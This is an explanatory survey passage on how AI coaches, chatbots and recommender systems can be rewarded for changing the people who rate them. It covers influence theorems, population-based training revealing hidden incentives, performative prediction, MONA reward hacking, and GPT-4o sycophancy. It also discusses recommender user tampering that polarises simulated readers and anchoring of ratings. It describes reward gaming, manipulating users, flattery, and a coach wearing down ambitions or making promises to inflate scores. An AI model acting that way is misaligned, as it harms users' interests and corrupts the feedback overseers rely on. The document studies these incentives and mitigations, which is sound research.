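Suppose the coach is rated daily, and an ambitious user rates honest coaching at 5 a day for as long as it continues. The coach could instead spend 30 days wearing down the user's ambitions, with a rating of 0 on each of those days, and then get 6 a day from a user who is easier to please. Over 90 days, the ratings total 450 for honest coaching and 360 for persuasion. Over a year, they total 1,825 and 2,010. A company that tested the coach for three months would find that honest coaching scored higher, but persuasion would score higher under any contract longer than 180 days.

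The theorem compares changing the person with the best service the agent could provide without changing them. Improving that service removes the incentive to change the person only if it raises the original person's ratings at least to the level the changed person would give, which may be impossible for someone with high standards.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who goes back to his old views whenever the system stops, although the same arithmetic applies to him. It also assumes that rewards aren't discounted. With a discount factor γ, later rewards count for less, and their sum may never make up for the initial loss. With Bob's numbers and an endless series of steps, the system does best to leave him alone for ever if γ is below 0.55. Developers who care about long-term results usually want γ much closer to 1.

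### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers had disagreed about whether long horizons make influence more or less of a problem. Krueger and colleagues, among others, argued for keeping systems short-sighted, while work at YouTube suggested that a longer horizon could remove some bad incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps to carry out. It gives influence more time to make up for its early losses, as in Theorem 1. It also counts later losses in the score, which can make influence unattractive again.

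An abstract example in the paper's appendix contains all three. The agent chooses at the start between doing nothing and influencing the person, and must stick to its choice. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, and the person changes only after the second. The changed person rates the third step at 9, the fourth at 8, the fifth at 7 and so on, as if the novelty were wearing off, and the ratings eventually become negative.

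| Number of steps | Do nothing | Influence | What is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Doing nothing, as one step is too short to change the person |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Doing nothing, though influence is now possible |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Doing nothing, by a narrow margin |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Doing nothing |

Influence is the best strategy only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence at either and might wrongly conclude that there was none in between. Carroll and colleagues expect that for most real kinds of influence, the incentive appears or disappears only a few times as the horizon grows. However, they constructed an artificial case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and doing nothing is best at every even one.

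The paper uses clickbait as an example of influence that a longer horizon discourages. A recommender system can show a reader proper news or a misleading headline. The misleading headline gets a better response at first, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, so later responses are worse. In a made-up example, a trusting reader's reaction is worth 2 for news and 3 for clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, the reader permanently stops trusting the system, and the values fall to 1 for news and 0 for clickbait.

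With a horizon of one step, clickbait earns 3 and news earns 2. With a horizon of two, starting with clickbait earns at most 3 + 1 = 4, while showing news first and clickbait second earns 2 + 3 = 5. For any fixed end date, the best policy under real-time reward shows news until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because there are no later reactions for it to worsen. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their own version of the example.

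This end effect goes away if the system keeps looking ahead. If it plans two steps ahead at every step but takes only the first before planning again, it always postpones the clickbait to a last step that never arrives, so the reader gets only news. The 90-day coach, however, has a fixed end. On day 89 it can promise the user that their knee will stop hurting by the summer, and the survey will be over before the promise fails.

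Final reward deals with clickbait better than real-time reward does. The disillusioned reader later gives the misleading headline 0, so news scores 2 to clickbait's 0 even with a horizon of one, and clickbait gains nothing on the last step either. So final reward gives the worst result for Bob and the best for the newsreader. It applies the later judgment to the whole period, which helps when the influence makes the judge harsher, as clickbait does, but not when it makes the judge kinder, as conspiracy theories do. Hindsight feedback worked well in the television shop because a customer who had been lied to became a harsher judge.

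Changing the horizon to remove one kind of influence can introduce another. Carroll and colleagues sketch a recommender system that can use clickbait immediately and could also, over a longer period, make its users addicted. A short horizon favours clickbait, but a horizon long enough that clickbait no longer increases the system's total reward may also be long enough for addiction to increase it. There may be no horizon that rules out both. Whether deployed recommender systems discover such long-term strategies was an open question when the paper appeared in 2024.

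### What the model leaves out

Carroll and colleagues chose Bob's ratings to be values they thought people might plausibly report, rather than measuring them. They also assumed that the designer already knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. Their examples prove that an objective can favour unwanted influence, but we can't infer from them how often this happens or whether real people's standards move as easily as Bob's.

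The inaction policy is also hard to define. In the clickbait example, the system has to recommend something, so Carroll and colleagues count showing news as doing nothing, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. For the 90-day coach, the natural evolution might be what would have happened with no coach at all. Many users would then have given up by the third week, and a coach that helped them keep their ambitions would count as influencing them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how much an AI system may shift people's preferences, treats the right baseline as dependent on context. In education, for example, the comparison might be with a human tutor rather than with no teaching.

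The definition of influence doesn't measure size either. A coach has influenced somebody whether it makes them slightly fonder of mornings or ends a lifelong ambition. *Constructive Alignment* addresses this by measuring how far preferences diverge from the baseline at each step and in total. The definition can even include appetite, since an assistant that serves breakfast changes how much the user wants breakfast afterward. Carroll and colleagues think that such changes generally shouldn't count as changes in a person's reward function, but they note that current methods for learning what people want don't reliably separate appetite, mood, belief and preference.

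The numbers also don't determine whether an influence is welcome. In an example with the same structure as Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want the app to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energised she is glad it did. Every calculation about Bob applies to her, yet many people would judge the two cases differently. The difference may lie partly in how people feel about being changed in a particular way. The model doesn't directly represent this, because its reward function can rate the act of showing Bob a video but not the change in his standards.

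A more basic objection is that people's wants may not take the form of a reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that RLHF, DPO and several related methods assume such a function describes human preferences well, and that critics have long disputed this way of thinking. Carroll and colleagues use a separate reward function for each cognitive state instead of one per person, which relaxes the assumption but still relies on it.

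Ratings in the model are also always sincere and correctly recorded. The model therefore suits the case of a coach that lowers the user's hopes or changes how they remember the 90 days, since both alter the user's sincere opinion. It fits less well when a user gives a generous answer because they fear losing the coach. It doesn't cover the doubled step count, because it contains no record that could differ from the judgement behind it.

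The calculations also concern the best possible policies, which a learning agent may never find. With real-time reward and three steps, Bob's system gets a total reward of 30 by doing nothing and 100 by influencing him at every step. Every other plan is worse than doing nothing. If the system shows him a conspiracy video only at the first step, it gets −100 from the original Bob, −100 from the converted Bob, who wanted more, and 10 once he has recovered. An agent that experiments with one video at a time would therefore learn not to influence him.

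## How can training reveal an incentive the designers thought was absent?

A system that experiments with one conspiracy video at a time will learn not to show them to Bob. But suppose its designers run many copies that behave slightly differently and, after three steps, keep the copy with the highest total reward. The winner will be a copy that happens to show Bob a conspiracy video at every step. Although the reward is the same as before and no copy plans ahead, comparing the copies' totals selects a strategy that step-by-step learning misses.

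Krueger and colleagues studied this effect in 2020 using very small simulated learners, some with only one adjustable number. Since then, researchers have found a similar effect in language models, and companies have begun choosing between chatbots in ways similar to how Bob's system was selected.

### Predicting users or making them predictable

A news site that predicts which articles people will click on can improve its accuracy by learning more about its readers or by changing its readership so that clicks become easier to predict. The second way is an example of *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a learning system's future inputs that the system itself caused. If engineers train a crash predictor on summer data and then use it on snowy roads, its inputs also shift, but this shift isn't auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause the change in weather.

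The site can change who its readers are. Suppose half click only on football and the other half click on a range of topics. If the site shows only football, the readers with broader tastes will leave and accuracy will rise, although nobody's tastes have changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The site can also change what its readers want, perhaps by making the remaining readers fonder of football after weeks of seeing it. This is concept shift, and it includes the preference shifts that the 90-day coach could cause. Site-wide click counts look much the same in both cases, so anyone measuring preference shift has to follow individual readers.

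Such shifts can be welcome. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen, which changes the system's future data as its designers wanted.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if it is present but not revealed, meaning that the behaviour would improve the score but the learner would not pick it up even with unlimited capacity and training. Machine learning routinely relies on hidden incentives. A model could get a perfect test score by memorising the answers, so researchers keep the answers out of its training data. Memorising them would still raise its score, but the model has no way to learn to do it. Training with a horizon of one step similarly hides the benefits of changing users. An engineer who doesn't know what the training method is hiding could later change the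 method and reveal the incentive.

### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" for learning algorithms, borrowing programmers' term for a small check of a single function. In each test, the learner is supposed to do as well as it can at the present step, and it fails if it accepts a worse result now to make later steps easier. The tests are so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue the incentive to do this if training revealed it.

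In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, with no clues. Both have an average of 0, so the intended prediction is 0 for both. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first normally has a variance of σ², but it is exactly 0 if the learner's prediction for the second number was above 0.5 at the previous step.

The score is the squared error. For a prediction p of a number with average 0 and variance v, the expected squared error is p² + v. The two strategies therefore have these expected errors per step, once the first step is over:

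intended answer = (0 + σ²) + (0 + 1) = σ² + 1

predicting just over 0.5 for the second number = (0 + 0) + (0.25 + 1) = 1.25

If σ² is 1, the intended answer has an error of 2 and the worse prediction has an error of 1.25. But moving the second prediction from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.25 to the current step's error, and the benefit comes one step later.

The repeated-choice test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before.

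| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting now earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But it moves the agent to the upper row for the next step, where every reward is 1 lower. An agent that always cooperates stays in the bottom right cell and earns 0 a step, while one that always defects stays in the top left cell and earns −1/2. Over ten steps that begin after a cooperative choice, constant cooperation earns 0, and constant defection earns 1/2 once and −1/2 nine times, a total of −4.

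The designers want a short-sighted agent, so an agent that cooperates fails the test, which reverses the usual moral of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation represents any investment in a more favourable future, such as making a user easier to please.

### How selection revealed the incentive

Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed. In the prediction test, the learner adjusted its two predictions to reduce the current error. In the repeated-choice test, the learner used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when a high reward follows. With a discount factor of 0, only the current reward counted.

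Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a method from 2017 that trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every T steps, it ranks the learners by their performance at the last step and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The training of each learner is the *inner loop*, and the selection between learners is the *outer loop*. Engineers normally use an outer loop to find good settings, but this one also copies the behavior that the best learners have acquired.

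With population-based training and large populations, learners often failed both tests, even though the reward and the inner loop were unchanged. Failures were more common in larger populations, because they were more likely to contain an unusual learner that had invested in the future. Failures were also more common when the intervals were shorter, because selection happened more often.

When an interval lasts several steps, a learner that has been cooperating earns 0 at the last step and one that has been defecting earns −1/2, so selection copies the cooperator. Learners also failed when T was 1, which is more surprising because the outer loop then covered no more steps than the inner loop. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 1/2 and replaces another learner with its copy. At the next step, the copy earns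 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2 and comes last, so the copy replaces it. By the reward table, both defectors then earn −1/2, less than the remaining cooperators, so defection doesn't take over. Selection favors cooperation here because learners that cooperate now have usually cooperated before, and so tend to be in a better position.

To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues tried an outer loop that used REINFORCE to increase the total reward over each interval. It produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer interval was responsible. They also tested Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this test, it considered only immediate rewards and chose an action at random 10%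 of the time.

If the agent's previous choice were to cooperate half the time and defect half the time, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so Q-learning would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its choices. When it switches to defecting, it gets 1/2 once and then −1/2 repeatedly, which lowers its estimate for defecting until cooperating looks just as good. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. In a larger set, 10 of 30 runs failed.

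However, the Q-learning agent failed only when the researchers fixed its initial state as "cooperated" and gave it one artificial memory of defecting after a defection. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. This shows that a method meant to be short-sighted can fail without an outer loop, but it is not evidence that such failures are common.

### A news site with changing readers

The unit tests contain nothing resembling a user, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step one reader arrives, more often from a type that is more loyal to the site. The recommender chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on an article according to their interests. That type's loyalty then changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that article's topic grows. The growing interest represents the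 illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

The rules of this simulation make readers change regardless of what the recommender does. The experiment tested whether selection would add to that change. Twenty small neural networks learned to predict clicks, and in one condition copies of the most accurate networks replaced the least accurate every ten steps. The researchers turned off the random variation of settings, so the outer loop only copied the most accurate networks.

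Over 20 trials, selection made the networks accurate sooner. Readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of reader left.

Krueger and colleagues also compared the two conditions at equal accuracy, because more accurate recommenders might change their readers more for reasons unrelated to selection. Selection changed readers more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above 60%, and changed them less below that. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. If so, testing a weak version of a system could give false reassurance about a stronger one.

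The simulation's designers admit that it is crude. The results held only when the types of reader started out in roughly equal numbers and the mix of readers changed faster than the readers' interests did.

### Why moving learners around helped only in the simple tests

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, in which learners rotate through copies of the environment, moving to a new one at every step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round. A learner that cooperates gives up some of its own reward, and the benefit goes to the learner that arrives next. Since selection depends on relative performance, helping a rival lowers the learner's own chance of being selected.

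Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests nearly to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented Q-learning from settling into cooperation.

Swapping didn't work on the news site. With population-based training, readers changed about as fast and as much as they did without swapping. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made it harder for the networks to learn. Copies of a unit test stay nearly identical, but copies of the news site grow apart as their readers change, so a recommender that has adapted to one readership is moved to another that needs different predictions. Krueger and colleagues concluded that swapping doesn't suit such an environment.

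The 90-day coach would have the same problem, since users become less alike over three months. Swapping would also discourage good coaching. If a different version of the coach took over each morning, any version that made the user more content would pass that benefit on to a competing version, whether it had lowered the user's hopes or improved their fitness. Designers who want long-term benefits therefore need other ways to remove the incentive.

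### Learning and steering

A mathematical theory of the subject also began in 2020, when Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues published *Performative Prediction*, which studies models that change the data they are meant to predict. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. If a video site predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, that person becomes more likely to click on it. A forecast of light traffic on a road makes light traffic less likely, because drivers switch to that road.

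In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed population. In performative prediction, they come from D(θ), the population as it behaves when model θ is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on population D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the error of a new model θ, which replaces a current model φ, into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

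The first part is the new model's error on people as they behave now, and reducing it is *learning*. The part in brackets is how much that error changes because the new model changes people, and lowering it is *steering*. If the new model would have an error of 0.30 on today's readers but 0.20 once it has changed them, steering accounts for −0.10.

Suppose a company collects data under its current model, trains a new model on them, deploys it and repeats. Each round of training reduces only the error on the data already collected. Each deployment still changes people, but training doesn't select a model for how it will change them. Under certain conditions this process converges to a *stable* model, which is the best fit to the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict them, even if another model would have a lower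 error once people had changed in response to it.

To find that other model, the company has to try different models on real people, since nobody can observe D(θ) before θ is in use. Steering therefore affects the score once the company compares the results of deployed models. How much the company can gain this way depends on its influence over users. *Performative Power* (2022) shows that a firm with little influence cannot do better than ordinary learning from existing data, while a firm with more can profit from steering. Competition and outside options reduce that influence, so the company has more to gain from a coach that users can no longer manage without.

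Much of the early theory assumed that a small change in the model causes only a small change in people. That assumption fails when decisions depend on a threshold, for example when doctors treat every patient above a certain predicted risk. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops the assumption and proves that a company can always reach stability by choosing at random among several models, with the number of deployments growing only with the logarithm of the precision required. Stability means only that retraining has nothing left to correct, and the population may have changed a great deal along the way. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same population, regardless of which models people encountered before, which is more realistic for a traffic forecast than for three months of coaching.

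### The same effect in language models

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the same rewards and varied only how far into the future rewards counted toward an action. In one task, the model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and was rewarded for making them correct. It then wrote the program and was rewarded for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the second reward, so the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, for example by giving them all the same answer.

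When the researchers trained each step only on its own reward, the model didn't learn this trick. It earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests. As in the 2020 unit tests, the incentive was present throughout, and the training method determined whether the model learned to act on it. The setting was artificial, since the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer to leave it room to improve.

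In a further experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and the loan decision was based on the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The rewriting model did not learn to pass on the nationality when it was trained with a one-step horizon and another language model judged its text. Farquhar and colleagues then kept the one-step horizon but based the approval on an outcome, scoring the decision that a fixed model made after reading the text. The rewriting model learned to describe applicants more or less favourably according to nationality, and the decision-making model responded to the tone. A short horizon does not remove the incentive to influence a later outcome if the immediate reward already includes that outcome. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a concrete failure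 of hindsight feedback, the approach that made Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot more truthful.

Outer loops can also arise without anyone designing them. People publish the chatbot answers they find useful, and developers later train new models on web text that includes them. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that training on only the outputs people keep amounts to a form of REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for kept outputs and 0 for discarded ones. REINFORCE weights each output by its reward, so the discarded ones contribute nothing to the update.

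In one set of experiments, a small model solved planning puzzles, and a program kept the valid solutions to train the next version. After five generations, the model solved more than twice as many puzzles as at the start. Flattery can't affect a program that checks puzzles, so the experiments don't test influence on users. In public use, though, the hidden reward is whatever leads people to keep and share an answer.

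### Choosing a model by its 30-day results

If the company behind the 90-day coach trains it only on same-day ratings, the coach cannot learn from the 90-day score. This protection disappears if managers use that score to decide which version of the coach to keep.

Suppose the company trains 20 versions on same-day ratings, gives each to a thousand users for 30 days, and builds the next generation from the four with the best results. This selection is an outer loop with a 30-day interval. If some versions happen to talk users out of ambitious targets, and this raises their scores, the company will keep those versions even though they were trained only on same-day ratings. This is an inference from the simulations and the theory. None of the studies described here has tested whether 30-day selection makes a language model more manipulative.

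The timing of the score also matters. Suppose users rate an honest version at 5 every day. They rate a discouraging version at 3 for the first 20 days, while it lowers their hopes, and at 7 for the last 10. The honest version has the higher total, 150 to 130, but the discouraging version leads 7 to 5 on day 30. A survey on the last day leaves out the low ratings users gave while they were being persuaded. Population-based training in the unit tests likewise ranked learners only by their last step.

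Companies already choose between chatbots by results over shorter periods. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Reinforcement learning improved one reply at a time, a horizon of one step. Meta then compared new versions with the current one in seven-day A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one version or the other. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement, raising how regularly people used the product by up to 8.8% and how much its users used it by up to 19.4%. Meta also replaced one reinforcement learning method with another because it produced more engagement in these tests, so the outer loop selected the training method as well as the model.

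Unlike context swapping, an A/B test may keep users on one version for the whole week. If it does, that version's result includes the benefit of anything it did to them on the first day. Nie and colleagues report engagement but not whether users' wants or habits changed, so their results can't show whether engagement reflects better conversation or growing dependence.

OpenAI had a public failure with this kind of selection in April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company tested several candidate updates to its GPT-4o model and one stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Staff responsible for the chatbot's tone thought it was too eager to flatter. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025)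 confirms that favourable A/B tests outweighed the testers' doubts. It also says that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward probably contributed to the flattery. The A/B tests therefore helped get a flattering model released, but they may not have caused the flattery. Flattery also doesn't take a month to work, so the case is weak evidence about slower kinds of influence.

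There is also good reason to doubt that such selection has had much effect so far. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post that compares these tests to evolution, points out that each proposed update yields only one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, and suggests that A/B testing probably hasn't played a major part in shaping models yet. Meta's eight launch decisions would provide about eight bits in total, which is far too little to build an elaborate 30-day strategy from nothing but enough to select a version that already has one. The simulated populations went through many more rounds of selection, with up to 1,000 learners at a time. A company that automates its tests and compares more versions more often moves closer to the conditions in which Krueger and colleagues saw the most failures.

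## Do recommender systems shift the preferences they are scored on?

Recommender systems choose which videos, articles or products a person sees, and they are usually rewarded when that person clicks. They were widely used long before chatbots, and companies including YouTube and Meta have trained them with reinforcement learning to increase engagement over many steps, so they are a good place to look for systems that have learned to change the people who score them.

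In a simulation, researchers can see how a recommender changes each user's preferences, but they also wrote the rules by which those preferences change. Experiments with real people avoid this problem, but researchers can't observe preferences directly and must infer them from clicks, ratings or viewing time.

### Polarising simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term *user tampering* for a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. They analyse it with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from an agent's decisions, through the things those decisions affect, to the reward. The route that designers intend is short:

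recommendation → click → reward

This leaves out the user's interests, which the recommender's data don't fully capture. Suppose two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other saw his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but she is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Since reading can also change what people are interested in, there is another route:

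recommendation → later interests → later click → reward

Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can change the user's interests and would earn more reward by doing so. A recommender *exploits* tampering if it ever makes a recommendation that it wouldn't have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change interests. This second definition also covers a recommender that avoids clickbait because clickbait puts readers off, so the definition doesn't separate harmful influence from considerate behaviour.

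Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a learning algorithm would find the longer route. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users start with different probabilities of clicking on each type of source.

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
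| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, when a left-wing or right-wing user receives an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. The rule draws on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

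The recommender used Q-learning, this time counting later clicks as well as immediate ones. With left-wing users, it learned a strategy in three phases. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which the users now liked more than they had at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise the centrist user, so it recommended what that user already liked. The same phases appeared with users who were not in the training data.

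In the middle phase, the recommender gives up some clicks to get more later. A strong left user clicks on a right-wing article with probability 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a left-wing article, so showing seven right-wing articles loses about 2.1 clicks. If those seven raised the user's interest in left-wing articles to the maximum, the last 15 recommendations would bring 15 × (0.75 − 0.40) = 5.25 extra clicks.

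Kasirzadeh and Evans also found that a simpler recommender earned about as much reward as the trained one. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then kept recommending whichever had done best. They conclude that training can settle on a harmful policy even when a safer one earns a similar reward. However, the simpler recommender's ten random choices include about three articles from the opposing side, so it also polarised its users to some extent, even though it had not learned to.

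The simulation shows that ordinary Q-learning can find this kind of strategy from clicks alone, without the selection between copies that Krueger and colleagues used on their news site. The researchers programmed the simulated users to become more partisan after a few articles from the other side, so the result isn't evidence that real readers would react that way.

### Forecasting what a new recommender would do to its users

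One way to remove the incentive is to reward a recommender for the clicks it would have received if the user's interests had never changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that this would poorly serve a user who becomes interested in politics on their own. A better method would have to allow for changes that would have happened without the recommender.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose such a method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent each item x and the user's preferences u at a given moment as vectors, or lists of numbers. An item's engagement value is the dot product u · x, which is larger when the two vectors are more alike. In the experiments, each vector is a direction on a circle, so an item is worth 1 if it points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 if it is at a right angle to them, and −1 if it points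 the opposite way.

A company can't look up its users' preferences, but it does have records of what it showed them and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues use these records to train a forecasting model:

1. The model reads a user's history and estimates what their preferences will be at the next step.
2. A *choice model*, which the designers have to supply, converts those preferences into a probability of choosing each of the next items.
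3. Training adjusts the forecasting model so that the items people really chose become more probable.

To predict the effects of a recommender that nobody has used yet, the researchers let it select the next items, then simulate the user's choice by sampling from the predicted probabilities. They add that choice to the user's history and repeat. They average many such runs to estimate how the new recommender would change people's preferences.

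A forecast doesn't reveal whether a shift is harmful. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define harmful shifts. Instead, they name some *safe shifts*, which they trust not to be especially problematic, and treat large departures from them as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, which they approximate by the changes that would occur if a recommender picked items at random. Ideally, they would use the changes in a person who could see and digest all the available content, but no such person exists to provide the data. (Whether natural change is also a good moral standard is a separate question.)

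They measure the departure from a safe shift as

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe)]

where E means the average over what might happen, xₜ is the item the user chose at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, and uₜ(safe) is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. D is large when people like what they choose only because the recommender has changed them. The training objective subtracts a penalty for each of the two safe shifts:

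engagement − ν₁ · D(initial) − ν₂ · D(natural)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the penalties count. Expanding the two D terms gives an equivalent objective:

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by natural preferences

The experiments gave all three values equal weight, so training favoured items that suited the user's initial preferences, their current preferences and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

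This penalty can miss a shift in preferences because it measures changes only through the items chosen. If a user's preferences move from 80° to 120° on the circle while the user keeps choosing items at 100°, the value of those choices stays the same and D is 0.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could compare its forecasts with true preferences only in simulation. The users started with preferences around 130° and tended to adopt preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy better. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80°, and even less randomly near 270°, which made high engagement easier to achieve. Random recommendations moved most users towards 80°. Reinforcement learning for long-term engagement moved them towards 270° instead, and a short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree.

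The results below come from *oracle* training and evaluation, which used the true rules of user behaviour. Each number is the total value of a user's choices, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Preferences used to value the choices | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Long-term, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender had induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
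| The users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Standard engagement figures correspond to the first row, where the unpenalised long-term recommender scores highest, at 7.49. Judged by the users' initial preferences, the same recommendations were worth −0.08, about as much as a series of items the users felt neutral about. The gap can be this large because an item at 270° is worth 1 to a user whose preferences have moved to 270°, but cos 140° = −0.77 to the same user when their preferences were at 130°.

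The penalised long-term recommender scored 6.21 when judged by its users' initial preferences, but only 5.28 when judged by their final ones. Avoiding the shift reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might disagree.

The penalised recommender predictably did well on the lower two rows, because its training rewarded exactly those values. In a harder test, the researchers trained a penalised recommender entirely on choices simulated with the forecasting model instead of the true rules. It still scored 5.48 by induced preferences and 5.61 by initial ones.

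The forecasts were less reliable for measuring harm. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm from the worst one, the unpenalised recommender. It estimated that recommender's value, measured by users' initial preferences, at 1.28, when the true value was −0.08.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a recommender would gain from manipulating preferences. They based the users' behaviour on an economic theory of how people choose what to want, and real preferences may change in more complicated ways. The results therefore support using the method to find and reduce an incentive to manipulate preferences where one exists, but do not show how common such incentives are.

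### How a predicted rating affects the real one

Many recommenders show people a predicted rating and later ask them for their own. Cosley, Lam and colleagues, in *Is seeing believing?* (2003), tested whether the prediction affects the rating people give. They asked people to re-rate films. People rated consistently when they saw no prediction. When the researchers showed a false prediction one point above or below a person's original rating, the new ratings tended to move in the same direction.

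Those participants had to remember the films, so the prediction may have filled gaps in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues removed this possibility in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011) by asking for ratings immediately after viewing. In their first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of the same little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most also saw a made-up prediction before giving their rating, either before or after the episode. Some were told that the prediction came from a system in early testing.

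| Displayed prediction | Shown before the episode | Shown after the episode | Shown before, from a system still in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |

People who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22. For the ordinary system, high and low predictions led to ratings more than half a point apart. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the tendency for a judgement to stay close to a number the person has just seen. For the system still in testing, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

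In a second experiment, 197 people watched programmes chosen by a working recommender. The researchers showed its predicted ratings either unchanged or shifted up or down by 1.5 points. On average, people who saw a raised prediction rated the programme 0.40 points above the recommender's original prediction, while people who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 points below. Showing an unchanged prediction had almost no effect compared with showing none.

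A third experiment, in which 61 people rated jokes, varied the size of the change to the prediction. On average, each point added to or subtracted from the prediction moved the rating by 0.35 points in the same direction. A journal article on the research, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), concludes that the effect is continuous and linear.

A system that shows users its predictions can therefore appear more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would have given a joke 3 points, but the recommender shows them a prediction of 4. If the displayed prediction shifts the rating at the average rate, the person rates the joke 3.35, and the recorded error is 0.65 instead of 1. The recommender then learns from the altered rating.

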